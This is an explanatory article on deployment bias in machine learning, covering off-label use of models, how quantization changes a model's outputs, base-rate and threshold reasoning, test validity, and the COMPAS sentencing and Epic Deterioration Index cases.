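# Deployment bias: AI models used outside their intended purpose, and how quantization changes their behaviour

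## What is deployment bias, and what does quantization have to do with it?

Deployment bias is the error or harm that arises when people use a machine-learning model, or interpret its output, in ways its developers did not build and test it for. For example, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime may end up helping a judge set the length of a sentence. Quantization can cause a related problem. It stores the numbers inside a model with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory and often runs faster, but the quantized copy does not always give the same answers as the model the developers tested. In both cases, people rely on test results obtained under other conditions, and those results may no longer hold.

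### From records to decisions

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has learned from examples. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate this with an imaginary loan-approval system. A team records the income, debts and occupation of 1,000 people, and whether each repaid an earlier loan. It uses 600 of these records for training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights until its outputs come close to what really happened. The weights are numbers that set how much each input raises or lowers the output. A simple loan model might have a few dozen weights, while a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, has billions.

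The team uses another 100 records to choose between candidate versions of the model and sets aside the last 300 until the end. During evaluation, it runs the finished model on those 300 and reports the result. The team has to decide which errors to measure, because a model that rarely turns down people who would have repaid, which is what applicants worry about, can still often recommend people who will not repay, which is what lenders worry about. The team may also test the model on benchmarks, which are existing datasets used to compare models.

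Deployment is the step in which an organisation, the deployer, puts the model to use. The loan model gives a score between 0 and 1, so the deployer must decide which scores lead to a refusal and design the screen on which a bank employee sees the result. It may also need to change the model, for instance to make its results easier to explain. The people who now apply for loans may not resemble the people in the records. The deployer is often not the developer who trained and tested the model.

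### Where the decision departs from the test

Suresh and Guttag define deployment bias as "a mismatch between the problem a model is intended to solve" and its actual use. It is one of seven sources of harm in their framework. The other six are historical bias (accurate data that reflect an unjust world), representation bias (too few examples of some part of the population), measurement bias (poor proxies, such as arrests used to measure crime), aggregation bias (one model for groups that need different ones), learning bias (modelling choices that widen performance gaps) and evaluation bias (test data that do not represent the people the model will be used on).

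An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), listed six sources, without learning bias, and described deployment bias as occurring when "a system is used or interpreted in inappropriate ways". The later wording is more useful because it drops "inappropriate", which leaves open who is to judge, and instead compares the problem the model was meant to solve with how people use it, both of which one can in principle look up. A system's intended use is the task, users and setting for which its developer built and tested it. Off-label use, a phrase borrowed from medicine, is use for a task outside that intended use.

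Suresh and Guttag also put the idea into symbols. Call the learned function f. Given the measured features x of a new case, such as one applicant's income and debts, it produces a prediction f(x). To evaluate f, the team applies a scoring rule k to its predictions on test cases with known outcomes. The result is E:

E = k(f, test cases)

E depends on f and on the test cases, and on nothing that happens after the prediction. For what happens afterwards there is a further function, h, which stands for the people and institutions that act on the model's output. They combine that output with other information from their surroundings, z, and arrive at a decision d. In compact form:

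d = h(f(x), z)

Evaluation covers f. Deployment bias enters through h.

Suppose that the loan model is right about 270 of the 300 test cases, an accuracy of 90 per cent, and that the bank refuses a loan whenever the predicted chance of default is above one half. A landlord then buys access to the scores and turns away every prospective tenant with a score above 0.2. The weights in f have not changed, and its accuracy on the bank's test is still 90 per cent. But the landlord uses a different threshold and, more importantly, wants to predict whether tenants will pay their rent, which people who fall behind on a loan may still do. The 300 test records contain nothing about rent, so they can't be used to calculate how often the landlord is wrong.

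This kind of failure can also occur when a model is used for its intended purpose. If the bank's own employees approve low scores without reading the file, and question high scores only when they like the applicant, the bank's loan decisions can be worse than the accuracy figure suggests. Suresh and Guttag regard this as a common route to deployment bias. Developers build and evaluate a system as if it acted alone, but in practice its output is interpreted by people, who may trust it too much (automation bias) or read it as confirming what they already believed (confirmation bias). Developers can do little about h directly, because courts, banks and hospitals determine it.

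### Older and newer names for the problem

The idea that bias can arise in use predates the current generation of machine learning. *Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) distinguished bias that already exists in society before a system is built, bias that comes from technical design, and "emergent bias", which appears only in use with real users. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) explains that emergent bias tends to appear some time after the design is complete, because knowledge, the population or cultural values have changed, or because the users hold values that the designers did not assume. Its example is a model that predicts the risk of obesity from where a person lives. Eating habits in a district change over the years, and the medical definition of obesity may change too.

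Emergent bias is broader than deployment bias because it includes cases in which everyone keeps to the intended use but the world changes. In *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018) applied the term to machine learning and interpreted it as a feedback phenomenon. The loan model is a simple example. People the bank refuses never get the chance to repay, so the bank's next set of records will contain no evidence that any refusal was a mistake.

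Two categories from *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) are closer to the present definition. Transfer context bias occurs when someone uses an algorithm outside its intended contexts. A self-driving car made for American roads would perform badly in the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left. A system that a research hospital developed for allocating care might go wrong in a rural clinic if it assumed the hospital's level of resources. Interpretation bias is a mismatch between the information an algorithm produces and the information its user needs, and it can occur even within the intended context. Danks and London imagine a monitoring system that assigns each person a "surveillance value", which could measure how uncertain the person's identity is, how likely the person is to be doing something suspicious at the moment, or how much the person resembles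 known offenders in a database. A user who acts on the number without knowing which of these it measures may watch the wrong people.

Danks and London see some truth in the objection that all this is user error rather than the algorithm's fault. On interpretation, they reply that developers can rarely specify exactly what an output means in every context, so the user often has no correct reading to fall back on. On transfer, they argue that many cases people call algorithmic bias are in fact unwarranted extensions to a new context. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep a separate name for these cases.

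The boundary between deployment bias and bias in the training data is less firm than the names suggest, because it can depend on intention alone. If the makers of the car had intended it for the whole world, Danks and London would attribute the same failure on the same British road to biased training data. Suresh and Guttag's framework has the same problem. They count it as representation bias when a model built on data from Boston is used in Indianapolis, though one could also say that the model was meant for Boston and somebody misapplied it. They accept that their categories overlap. But nobody can establish deployment bias without first establishing what a model was for, and Danks and London observe that developers often leave that unstated.

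Later papers differ in their terminology. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (Ho and Beyan, 2020) repeats the 2019 definition of deployment bias under data analysis, and lists transfer context bias and interpretation bias under data modelling, as causes of algorithmic bias. The judge's misreading of a risk score could fall under both headings. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, September 2026), which presents a taxonomy of thirty types of bias, uses the term "use-case bias" when a system is designed, trained or evaluated for one use but people deploy or interpret it differently. Its example is a filter that learned to detect toxic comments on public forums and does this well. If moved to a private messaging app, the filter may flag sarcasm and slang between friends. In the paper's notation, the model fits the requirements of one system, S1, but its users now judge it against another,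 S2. This is deployment bias under another name, with the small advantage that the notation represents both settings.

### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" causes part of the confusion. Suresh and Guttag use it, including in "deployment bias", to mean a source of harm, a point in the making or use of a system at which something can go wrong. They say the word is heavily overloaded and that they use it mainly because others did before them.

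In everyday speech, and in much research on language models, "bias" means social bias, which is treating groups of people unequally or repeating stereotypes about them. Deployment bias can cause social bias, but either can occur without the other. The car on the wrong side of the road endangers everyone alike, and a chatbot can repeat stereotypes while doing the job its developer intended.

The oldest of the three meanings is systematic deviation. Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard, and whether it is bad depends on the standard. In the figures they cite, women made up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are statistically biased relative to the general population, but judging whether either deviation is unjust takes a moral standard and further facts. They add that some biases are useful. For example,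 a statistician may choose an estimator that is slightly off on average because it varies less on small samples. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski disagree. They define bias as systematic error, consider all such error undesirable, and do not apply the word to real, well-studied differences between populations, however unfair. The disagreement is mostly about usage, but it matters for quantization, where one has to specify what the deviation is from.

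### Where quantization belongs

This literature contains very little text linking quantization to deployment bias. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski review more than forty possible sources of bias, arranged by stage of a research project. They describe deployment bias, in the 2019 wording, at the end of the stage on selecting and training a model. They then add a single sentence saying that a model quantized for efficiency sometimes "can achieve different results than original model". They offer no data for this and cite no experiment.

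The observation itself is sound. Quantization rounds the weights, and a function with different weights can give different outputs. Its place under deployment bias is open to dispute. Write f_q for the function that results from rounding. The decision becomes

d = h(f_q(x), z)

and h may be exactly what it was. The same employees can read the same kind of score on the same screen and apply the same rule. If deployment bias enters through h, then quantization is something else, because it changes f.

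The category nearest to quantization's effects in Suresh and Guttag's framework is learning bias, in which a modelling choice makes performance more unequal. There they discuss compact models and cite 2020 work by Sara Hooker and colleagues showing that methods such as pruning, which removes weights from a model, can widen performance gaps at the expense of examples with under-represented attributes. They explain that a model with limited capacity preserves information about the most frequent features. Quantization also makes models compact, but they do not mention it there, and rounding a weight is different from deleting one, so the pruning result is at most a reason to look for the same effect in quantized models. Quantization could also change a model without causing learning bias, for example by making it slightly worse for everyone to the same degree.

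There is also a case for placing quantization under deployment, as the survey does. Quantization is often done after training and evaluation by someone who wants to run the model on cheaper hardware, and Suresh and Guttag themselves write that a model may need to change when it is deployed. Sorting problems by the stage at which they arise puts quantization under deployment, while sorting them by mechanism puts it with the other changes to f.

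Sorting by mechanism seems better because similar symptoms can have different causes and so need different remedies, a reason Suresh and Guttag give for having a framework. They describe a researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women and improves once she adds more records of women. A colleague tries the same remedy on a hiring model that rates women too low, but it fails because the model learned from human ratings that were themselves skewed. Similarly, the remedies Suresh and Guttag suggest for deployment bias, such as interfaces that convey how uncertain a prediction is, would not restore an answer that rounding had changed. Testing the quantized model would reveal that change but would not address the landlord's use of the model.

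A changed answer is not automatically a bias in the sense of systematic error. Here, each build (one particular quantized copy) is compared with the original, meaning the model before quantization. The original also makes mistakes, so a build may give a different answer and be right. Measurement is needed to tell whether a build's differences from the original lean in one direction.

With both deployment bias and quantization, what was tested differs from what is used. The landlord changed only the use of f, while a bank that installs a quantized build of its loan model changes only f. Both can also change at once. A company might take a language model that its developer tested as a general assistant and run a 4-bit build of it on its own computers to rank job applicants. The developer's published results would then describe neither the function nor the task, and if the rankings turned out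 badly, those results would not show which change caused the problem.

The gap caused by quantization is easier to measure than the landlord's. Anyone with access to the original model can run the same inputs through both versions and count the answers that change. The landlord has no such comparison to make, so to find out how well loan scores predict unpaid rent, he would have to accept some tenants with high scores and wait to see who pays.

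## Why can a model that tested well fail when it is used for something else?

A landlord who buys a bank's loan scores to screen tenants can go wrong in several ways at once. Unpaid rent is a different outcome from loan default. His applicants may fall behind more or less often than the bank's borrowers did, and a bad tenant costs him a different amount than a bad loan costs the bank. He may not know whether turning people away works better than asking for a larger deposit. Some of the model's inputs may also mean something different for people who have never borrowed. Any one of these five problems can make a well-tested model fail.

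Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call the general mistake the "portability trap", in which designers fail to see how a solution made for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. They trace the trap to the culture of computer science, which prizes code that works anywhere. Machine learning encourages the habit because it sorts problems by the form of the task. Predicting rearrest, loan default and poor performance at work are all "binary classification", a choice between two labels, so the same software handles all three. Even moving a model from one court's jurisdiction to another can cause trouble, they add, because local concerns about fairness differ.

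### The outcome is different

A model learns to predict the outcome recorded in its training data, so a model trained on rearrest records estimates the chance of rearrest. A judge passing sentence has other questions to answer, such as how much blame the defendant bears for the offence and whether a treatment programme would help. Youth tends to raise a rearrest score because young people are arrested more often, but many courts treat it as a reason for less blame. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of the score may therefore be punishing a defendant for being young, when his youth ought to count in his favour.

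Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of reoffending. Suresh and Guttag point out that police patrol minority communities more heavily, so the relation between crimes and arrests differs between communities. Testing will not reveal this problem if the test data also uses rearrest as its label, because a model that predicted arrests perfectly would get a perfect score however poorly arrests tracked crime.

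*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to judge how large the step is from a test result to a claim about something else. It separates criteria, which can be observed directly, from constructs, which cannot. Rearrest within two years is a criterion, for example, while blameworthiness is a construct. A conclusion needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. The paper's own example is an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That success is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because the two kinds of problem use overlapping techniques. The same success is much weaker evidence that the system reasons as well as a human expert, since human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability.

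### The condition is rarer

The base rate is the share of people who have the condition a test is meant to detect. In this example, two groups of 1,000 people take a test that correctly identifies 80 per cent of those with the condition (its sensitivity) and 90 per cent of those without it (its specificity).

| | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 20 |
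| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 160 of 240, or 67% | 16 of 114, or 14% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 89.8% |

With sensitivity s, specificity c and base rate b, the share of alarms that are correct is

s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

The test itself is no worse in the second group. False alarms simply outnumber correct ones because there are so many more healthy people to raise them about. Overall accuracy even goes up a little, so a deployer who watched only that figure would think the move had gone well. (A program that never raised an alarm would score 98 per cent in the second group.)

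Whether 14 per cent is a problem depends on what follows an alarm. It would be a bad basis for accusing anyone of fraud, but it may be fine if the next step is a cheap second test, especially because a clear result is now more trustworthy. Of the 886 people the test clears, 4 are missed cases, compared with 40 of 760 before.

Probabilities need a similar correction. Suppose a model was trained where 20 per cent of people had a condition and is now used where 2 per cent do. The correction multiplies the model's predicted odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, (2/98) ÷ (20/80), or about 0.08. A score of 0.5, or odds of one to one, becomes a probability of about 7.5 per cent. This assumes that people with the condition look the same to the model in both places, and that people without it do too. The assumption can fail because a hospital's patients may have more advanced disease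 than people who attend a screening programme, and advanced disease is often easier to spot.

### The mistakes cost more, or less

Suppose now that outcome and base rate have both stayed the same, and that the score is calibrated, which means that among people with a score of 0.3, about 30 per cent really do turn out to be cases. The deployer still has to choose the score at which to act. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. For a person with probability p, acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

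(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and, solving for p, when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

A court might use a model that gives the probability that a defendant will miss a hearing. If it uses this score to decide whom to phone with a check-up call, and considers a missed hearing nine times as bad as a needless call, the threshold for calling is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If it then uses the same score to decide whom to detain until the hearing, and considers a needless detention nine times as bad as a missed hearing, the threshold becomes 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. A defendant with a score of 0.4 should therefore get a phone call but not be detained. If the court kept the 0.1 threshold for detention, it would detain many people who would have turned up, even though the model had not changed.

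Selbst and colleagues compare hiring with criminal justice in the same way. When software screens job applications, a false positive means a little extra work for the employer, while a false negative ends the applicant's chances. In criminal justice, a false positive can keep someone in jail. People in the same setting may also disagree about which mistake is worse, as lenders and loan applicants do. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it shows the relative weight a given threshold puts on each mistake. The bank's cut-off of one half suits a lender for whom both mistakes cost the same. The landlord's 0.2 would suit someone who minds a bad tenant four times as much as losing a good one, if the score were calibrated for unpaid rent. Neither cut-off accounts for how a refusal affects the person refused.

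### A forecast is not a remedy

The threshold rule also assumes that acting on a true case removes the whole cost of a miss. A phone call may not. If calls prevent only a fraction r of the missed hearings that would otherwise occur, the rule becomes

p > C_FP / (C_FP + r × C_FN)

With the same costs of 1 and 9, the threshold stays at 0.1 if calls always work. It rises to 0.25 if they work a third of the time. If they never work, it rises to 1, and the court should phone nobody, however accurate its forecasts are.

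Worse, r can differ from person to person. Say one defendant has a 60 per cent chance of missing the hearing because he does not intend to come, and a call lowers that to 58 per cent. Another has a 30 per cent chance because she forgets appointments, and a call lowers it to 10 per cent. A hundred calls would prevent 2 missed hearings among people like him and 20 among people like her. A court that phones the people with the highest scores first will call him before her, even though a call to her is more likely to prevent a missed hearing.

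The court needs the difference between two probabilities, one with the call and one without. A risk score estimates at most one of them, often imperfectly, because the training records reflect whatever people did at the time. If a hospital has always treated a certain kind of patient urgently, its records will show those patients doing well, and a model trained on them may rate such patients as low risk. Anyone who then uses the score to decide who can wait would take away the treatment that kept those patients safe.

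Test designers know this problem from schools. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, joint guidelines from three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME), describes a district that tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away the low scorers. High scores may well predict good performance in kindergarten, but they don't show who would gain most from attending, and that might be the children with low scores.

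*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, a 2026 position paper on generative AI, applies similar reasoning to chatbots. It proposes evaluating "utility", meaning how using a system changes a user's ability to reach a goal, including how well the user performs afterwards without help. For example, testing whether a chatbot solves exercises correctly doesn't measure whether a student who has used it can do the next exercise alone.

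### The inputs change

A model built at a research hospital may rely on a blood test that a rural clinic rarely orders. Software often replaces the missing result with a typical value, and nothing in the model's score shows that this happened. If the clinic orders the test only for patients who already seem very ill, the same result comes from a different sort of patient than at the hospital.

The same input can also mean different things in different settings. Suresh and Guttag describe factories that use the number of errors workers make to measure the quality of their work. A factory that inspects more strictly will record more errors for work of the same quality, so a model trained on one factory's counts would misjudge the workers in another. Suresh and Guttag also describe research by Desmond Patton and colleagues on Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Some phrases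 that would suggest aggression elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper, and certain emojis had local meanings. The researchers learned this by hiring people from the community to interpret the posts, and a general-purpose language tool would have missed it.

Domain adaptation methods adjust a model to new data. Selbst and colleagues grant that these methods make a model portable to a limited degree, but object that they represent context only as a shift in the joint distribution of features and labels, that is, in how often each combination of inputs and outcomes occurs. This seems a fair description of the limit. The base-rate correction above is a simple adjustment of this kind, and it works when its assumptions hold. But the distribution does not include the court's view of needless detention, nor does it include blame if rearrest is the only recorded label.

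### Validity belongs to a use

A principle from educational and psychological testing covers all five mechanisms. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of what scores mean, not of the test itself. Each time a test is used with other groups or in other settings, people need evidence that this meaning, and the actions they base on it, still hold up. Messick's discussion of reading shows why. A test of subject knowledge that uses difficult prose is a flawed measure of knowledge because it understates what poor readers know. But if an employer uses the test to predict success in a job that requires both knowledge and reading, the difficult prose becomes relevant, even though the questions and scores are identical.

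The *Standards* therefore reject the phrase "the validity of the test" unless it refers to a specified interpretation and use. Under the *Standards*, the developer must supply evidence for the uses it intends, and a user who wants to use the test in a new way must justify that use, with new evidence if necessary.

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) proposed checking a use of test scores by listing the inferences that lead from the observed performance to the decision, and their assumptions, then looking for evidence on each. More ambitious claims need more evidence. Kane also argued that evidence for an interpretation of a score does not by itself validate a use based on it, and that rejecting a use need not discredit the interpretation. So a score that predicts rearrest well may still be unfit for sentencing.

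Some theorists reject this broad sense of "validity" because it conflates what a score means with whether anyone should act on it. The definition matters little for deployment bias, since someone who reserves "valid" for accurate measurement still has to justify separately how the score is used.

Salaudeen and colleagues apply the principle to AI evaluations such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If the set covers those subjects well, a high score supports the claim that a model can answer more questions of that kind. Claiming that the score also predicts accuracy in medical diagnosis would require evidence that the two are correlated. Claiming that it shows general reasoning ability would require a theory of how such reasoning relates to other abilities and to observable tasks, and Salaudeen and colleagues think AI research still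 lacks one.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a systematic review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all, and slightly under half gave no argument or evidence that they measured it. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are therefore largely useless. This conclusion is too strong, at least for narrow claims, because, as Salaudeen and colleagues argue, a benchmark that fails to measure "reasoning" can still be good evidence about a more modest question.

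Evidence can be sound for each step of an argument and still not support the conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, considers a benchmark on which a model answers questions about legal texts supplied to it, and a separate study of memos that a legal research tool drafts and lawyers review. Both concern "legal work" and may be well done, but the benchmark result does not support the finding about the memos, because the tool searches for its own sources and the lawyers correct its output. Reynolds argues that two results can be combined only if they match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if someone supplies evidence that connects them. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation measured hallucinations on more than 17 per cent of queries. Reynolds observes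 that developers and deployers each hold part of the evidence, and no single party sees all of it.

### When is reuse good enough?

Still, reuse often works. People put general-purpose language models to thousands of uses that no developer tested individually, and evaluating each one separately would cost too much. Salaudeen and colleagues call tailored evaluations for every claim intractable. They also cite evidence that when a new training method improves results on several benchmarks, it tends to help on new, real-world tasks too. A test can also be useful for prediction even if nobody can say what ability it measures.

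Local testing also has weaknesses. According to the *Standards*, the results of employment tests varied so much between workplaces that people once thought every employer needed its own study. Later analyses that pooled many studies found that, in some fields, much of this variation came from small samples and unreliable measurements. When there is already a lot of consistent evidence, a small local study can add little and may even mislead.

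This objection has considerable merit. However, evidence that better models stay better on new tasks can only help a deployer choose between models, not decide whether either is good enough or where to set the threshold. Pooling evidence also requires many studies of similar uses, which most deployers probably lack because AI systems change so quickly. US government guidance allows for both approaches. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that requirements and methods vary with the application, and it offers organisations a way to build their own assessments. In a separate draft on automated benchmarks, NIST accepts that these benchmarks cannot meet every objective but says they may be particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short.

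Some checks take little work. To check the effect of a different base rate, the deployer needs a rough local figure, which its own records may contain, and the sensitivity and specificity from the original test. Overall accuracy is not enough, because tests with the same accuracy can perform very differently at a new base rate. In the group where 20 per cent have the condition, a test that catches only 40 per cent of true cases but never raises a false alarm has the same 88 per cent accuracy as the test in the table. In the group where 2 per cent have it, all of that test's alarms are still correct, compared with 14 per cent for the test in the table.

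The deployer can account for how serious each kind of mistake is without new data about the model. If the developer kept the individual scores and outcomes from its test, the deployer can apply its own threshold to them and count the mistakes of each kind. Agreeing on how serious each kind is may take longer than counting them.

To check which outcome a model predicts, someone has to find out what the developer recorded as the label. This can reveal a mismatch in minutes, but it doesn't show how much the mismatch matters. The landlord could find that out with less waiting if he had old rent records and could obtain the loan scores his tenants had when they moved in. He still wouldn't learn whether the applicants he turned away would have paid their rent.

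A deployer can quickly compare which inputs are available in the old and new settings, how often they are missing and what range they cover. Checking whether the inputs still mean the same thing is harder, because it requires people who know the new setting or a sample of local cases with known outcomes.

The effect of an intervention is the hardest thing to estimate from existing data. Defendants whom the court phoned in the past probably differ from those it didn't, because a clerk picked the ones who seemed to need reminding. An earlier randomised trial would help, if its defendants and calls were similar to the court's. Without one, the court may have to choose at random whom to phone and compare how many in each group turn up.

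## What has happened when tools were put to new uses?

Judges in Wisconsin have consulted COMPAS, a risk score built for prison and probation staff, when sentencing defendants. Early in the pandemic, hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score built from records that ended in 2016, to monitor COVID-19 patients. Researchers could test the hospital score on these patients within months, and for one purpose it did about as well as before. The argument over COMPAS has lasted longer, partly because there is no known correct sentence to compare against.

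### A corrections tool at sentencing

The company Northpointe developed COMPAS in 1998 to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. Staff fill it in from the criminal file and an interview. It gives scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. It also lists needs that a programme might address, such as housing, work or help with substance abuse. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012.

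*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 2016) describes how COMPAS scores came to play a part in one man's sentencing. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge ordered a background report, which included Loomis's COMPAS scores, and these were high on all three scales. The report also included a warning against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison.

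The prosecutor nevertheless listed the scores among the factors that should determine the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under earlier supervision) and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision. The department that supplied the scores, the prosecutor who argued from them and the judge who cited them shared the decision to use COMPAS outside its intended purpose.

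The clearest mismatch is that COMPAS predicts reoffending, while a sentence also has to reflect blame and may be meant to deter other people. The court called a risk tool "a poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence.

Collins (2018), in *Punishing Risk*, finds another mismatch in the history of these tools. The first ones were built in the 1970s to help parole boards, and their designers deliberately left out traits that offenders weren't responsible for, such as race and gender. They later dropped employment and education too, because both were closely tied to race. In the 1990s, developers of correctional tools brought many such factors back to identify what staff could change about a person's life to make reoffending less likely. This made sense in corrections, where an officer who learns that someone is out of work can offer job training. In court, the same fact may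 help raise a score that counts in favour of prison. According to Wisconsin's corrections department, a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence.

The right response to a high score also differs between corrections and sentencing. Corrections staff aim to give intensive programmes to the people most likely to reoffend. Collins cites a meta-analysis in which such programmes reduced reoffending by 19 per cent among high-risk offenders but increased it by 4 per cent among low-risk ones, possibly because the low-risk offenders picked up attitudes from more serious offenders or lost a steady job. A high score therefore gives a probation officer a reason to put more effort into someone's rehabilitation, whereas a sentencing judge may treat it as a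 reason to imprison him. Neither the score nor the evidence on treatment programmes shows who would benefit from prison.

Other states have also moved correctional tools into court. Indiana uses the LSI-R, a 1995 questionnaire whose manual says it "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". In 2010 the Indiana Supreme Court approved its use at sentencing, but only to help decide how an offender should serve a sentence, not how long the sentence should be. According to Collins, more than twenty jurisdictions used risk scores at sentencing. Only Virginia had a tool made for the purpose, and *Judging Risk* reports that judges there varied greatly in how they used it.

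### What the defenders said

Supporters of the practice argue that judges have always tried to predict what offenders will do next, and that a statistical tool helps them do it better. The drafters of the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, adopted this view in their 2017 revision. They cited research in which statistical predictions were more accurate than the judgement of experienced professionals. They also hoped courts would use the scores to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, which would save money and reduce the harm to families.

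This is a serious argument, because a judge without COMPAS still has to guess and may guess worse, but it has two weaknesses. First, Collins cites a 2018 study by computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, which found a popular risk tool no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Second, even a much better forecast would improve only the part of sentencing that depends on forecasting. Collins adds that supporters promise both a new, rehabilitative kind of sentencing and a more accurate version of what judges already do, and that these promises are in tension.

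In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. Judges may consider the scores when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and setting the conditions of that supervision. They may not use the scores to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor on community supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

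The court also required every set of scores to come with a written notice to the judge. The notice must state, among other things, that the company keeps the weighting of factors secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk individuals, and that COMPAS was intended for corrections, not sentencing.

equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a statement from the firm that now sells the product, presents the ruling under a headline saying that the court affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. This is accurate as far as it goes. But Collins argues that the court's main distinction collapses in practice. If a defendant is eligible for probation, then deciding that he can't live safely in the community is the same as deciding to send him to prison. She seems to be right. The trial judge gave the risk assessment as one of his reasons for refusing probation, and the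 court allowed that to stand while endorsing a rule against using scores to decide on incarceration.

It is unclear whether COMPAS harmed Loomis. The trial judge later said that he had used the scores only to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. The higher court concluded that he had given them little or no weight, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. The judge's assurance is weak evidence, since someone who has already seen a score may not know what he would have done without it. But there is no strong evidence that the scores affected the sentence, so any harm to Loomis is inferred. Collins's wider claim that risk scores may increase imprisonment is also inferred from how the tools work. Testing it would require comparing sentences in similar cases with and without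 the scores.

### Was the fault in the use or in the label?

The accuracy of COMPAS is easier to study than its effect on sentences, but the results have been mixed. A 2007 review for California's corrections department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A second California study, in 2010, found that the general scale met the conventional standard for such tools but the violence scale did not. New York officials judged the accuracy of the recidivism scale satisfactory in 2012. When the Loomis ruling came out in 2016, Wisconsin had not yet completed a study of its own population, so its judges were reading scores that compared local defendants with a national sample. Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, complained that a court would not know which population defendants were being compared with.

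ProPublica, a news organisation, published the best-known test of COMPAS in May 2016. Its reporters studied the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They concluded that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was far more likely to rate black defendants as high-risk than white ones, and that it was more likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low-risk. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

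In a 2016 reply to ProPublica, Anthony Flores and colleagues objected that it had tested COMPAS on defendants awaiting trial, although the tool's makers had developed it on, and for, people under supervision after their cases were decided. A tool can perform worse on people unlike those it was built for. But if this objection discredits the test, it also counts against relying on the same scores for defendants awaiting trial. It should concern sentencing judges too, because a defendant awaiting sentence has not started the supervision for which COMPAS was developed. The Wisconsin report included a separate scale for pretrial risk, so the objection applies most strongly to using the other two scales before trial.

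Suresh and Guttag place the fault before deployment. They discuss the unequal error rates in Broward County under measurement bias, because COMPAS relies on arrest records, which reflect policing as well as crime. If they are right, even a probation officer who uses COMPAS as intended gets distorted scores. Using the same scores in the courtroom makes each mistake more serious, because it may lead to time in prison rather than an unnecessary treatment programme.

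Error rates can also differ between groups without either fault. Suppose a given score means the same chance of rearrest for every group, but rearrest is more common in one of them. More people in that group will have high scores, usually including a larger share of those who are never rearrested. The Broward figures are therefore direct evidence that error rates differed between groups, but they can't show on their own whether the label, the new use or the difference in rearrest rates was responsible.

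### A hospital score meets a new disease

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, built its Deterioration Index to warn staff when a patient's condition is likely to worsen. Epic trained the model on more than 130,000 hospital stays from 2012 to 2016 at three healthcare organisations. Every 15 minutes, the software combines the patient's age, vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means the patient is more likely to die or need resuscitation, a rapid-response team or intensive care within the next 12 to 38 hours.

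None of those patients had COVID-19. Yet KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020) reports that by April 2020 dozens of American hospitals were using the index on patients who did, before anyone had shown that it worked for them. Doctors said they could not wait for validation that might take months or years. Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford tests EHR tool* reports that Stanford's hospital system chose the index because its records software already included it.

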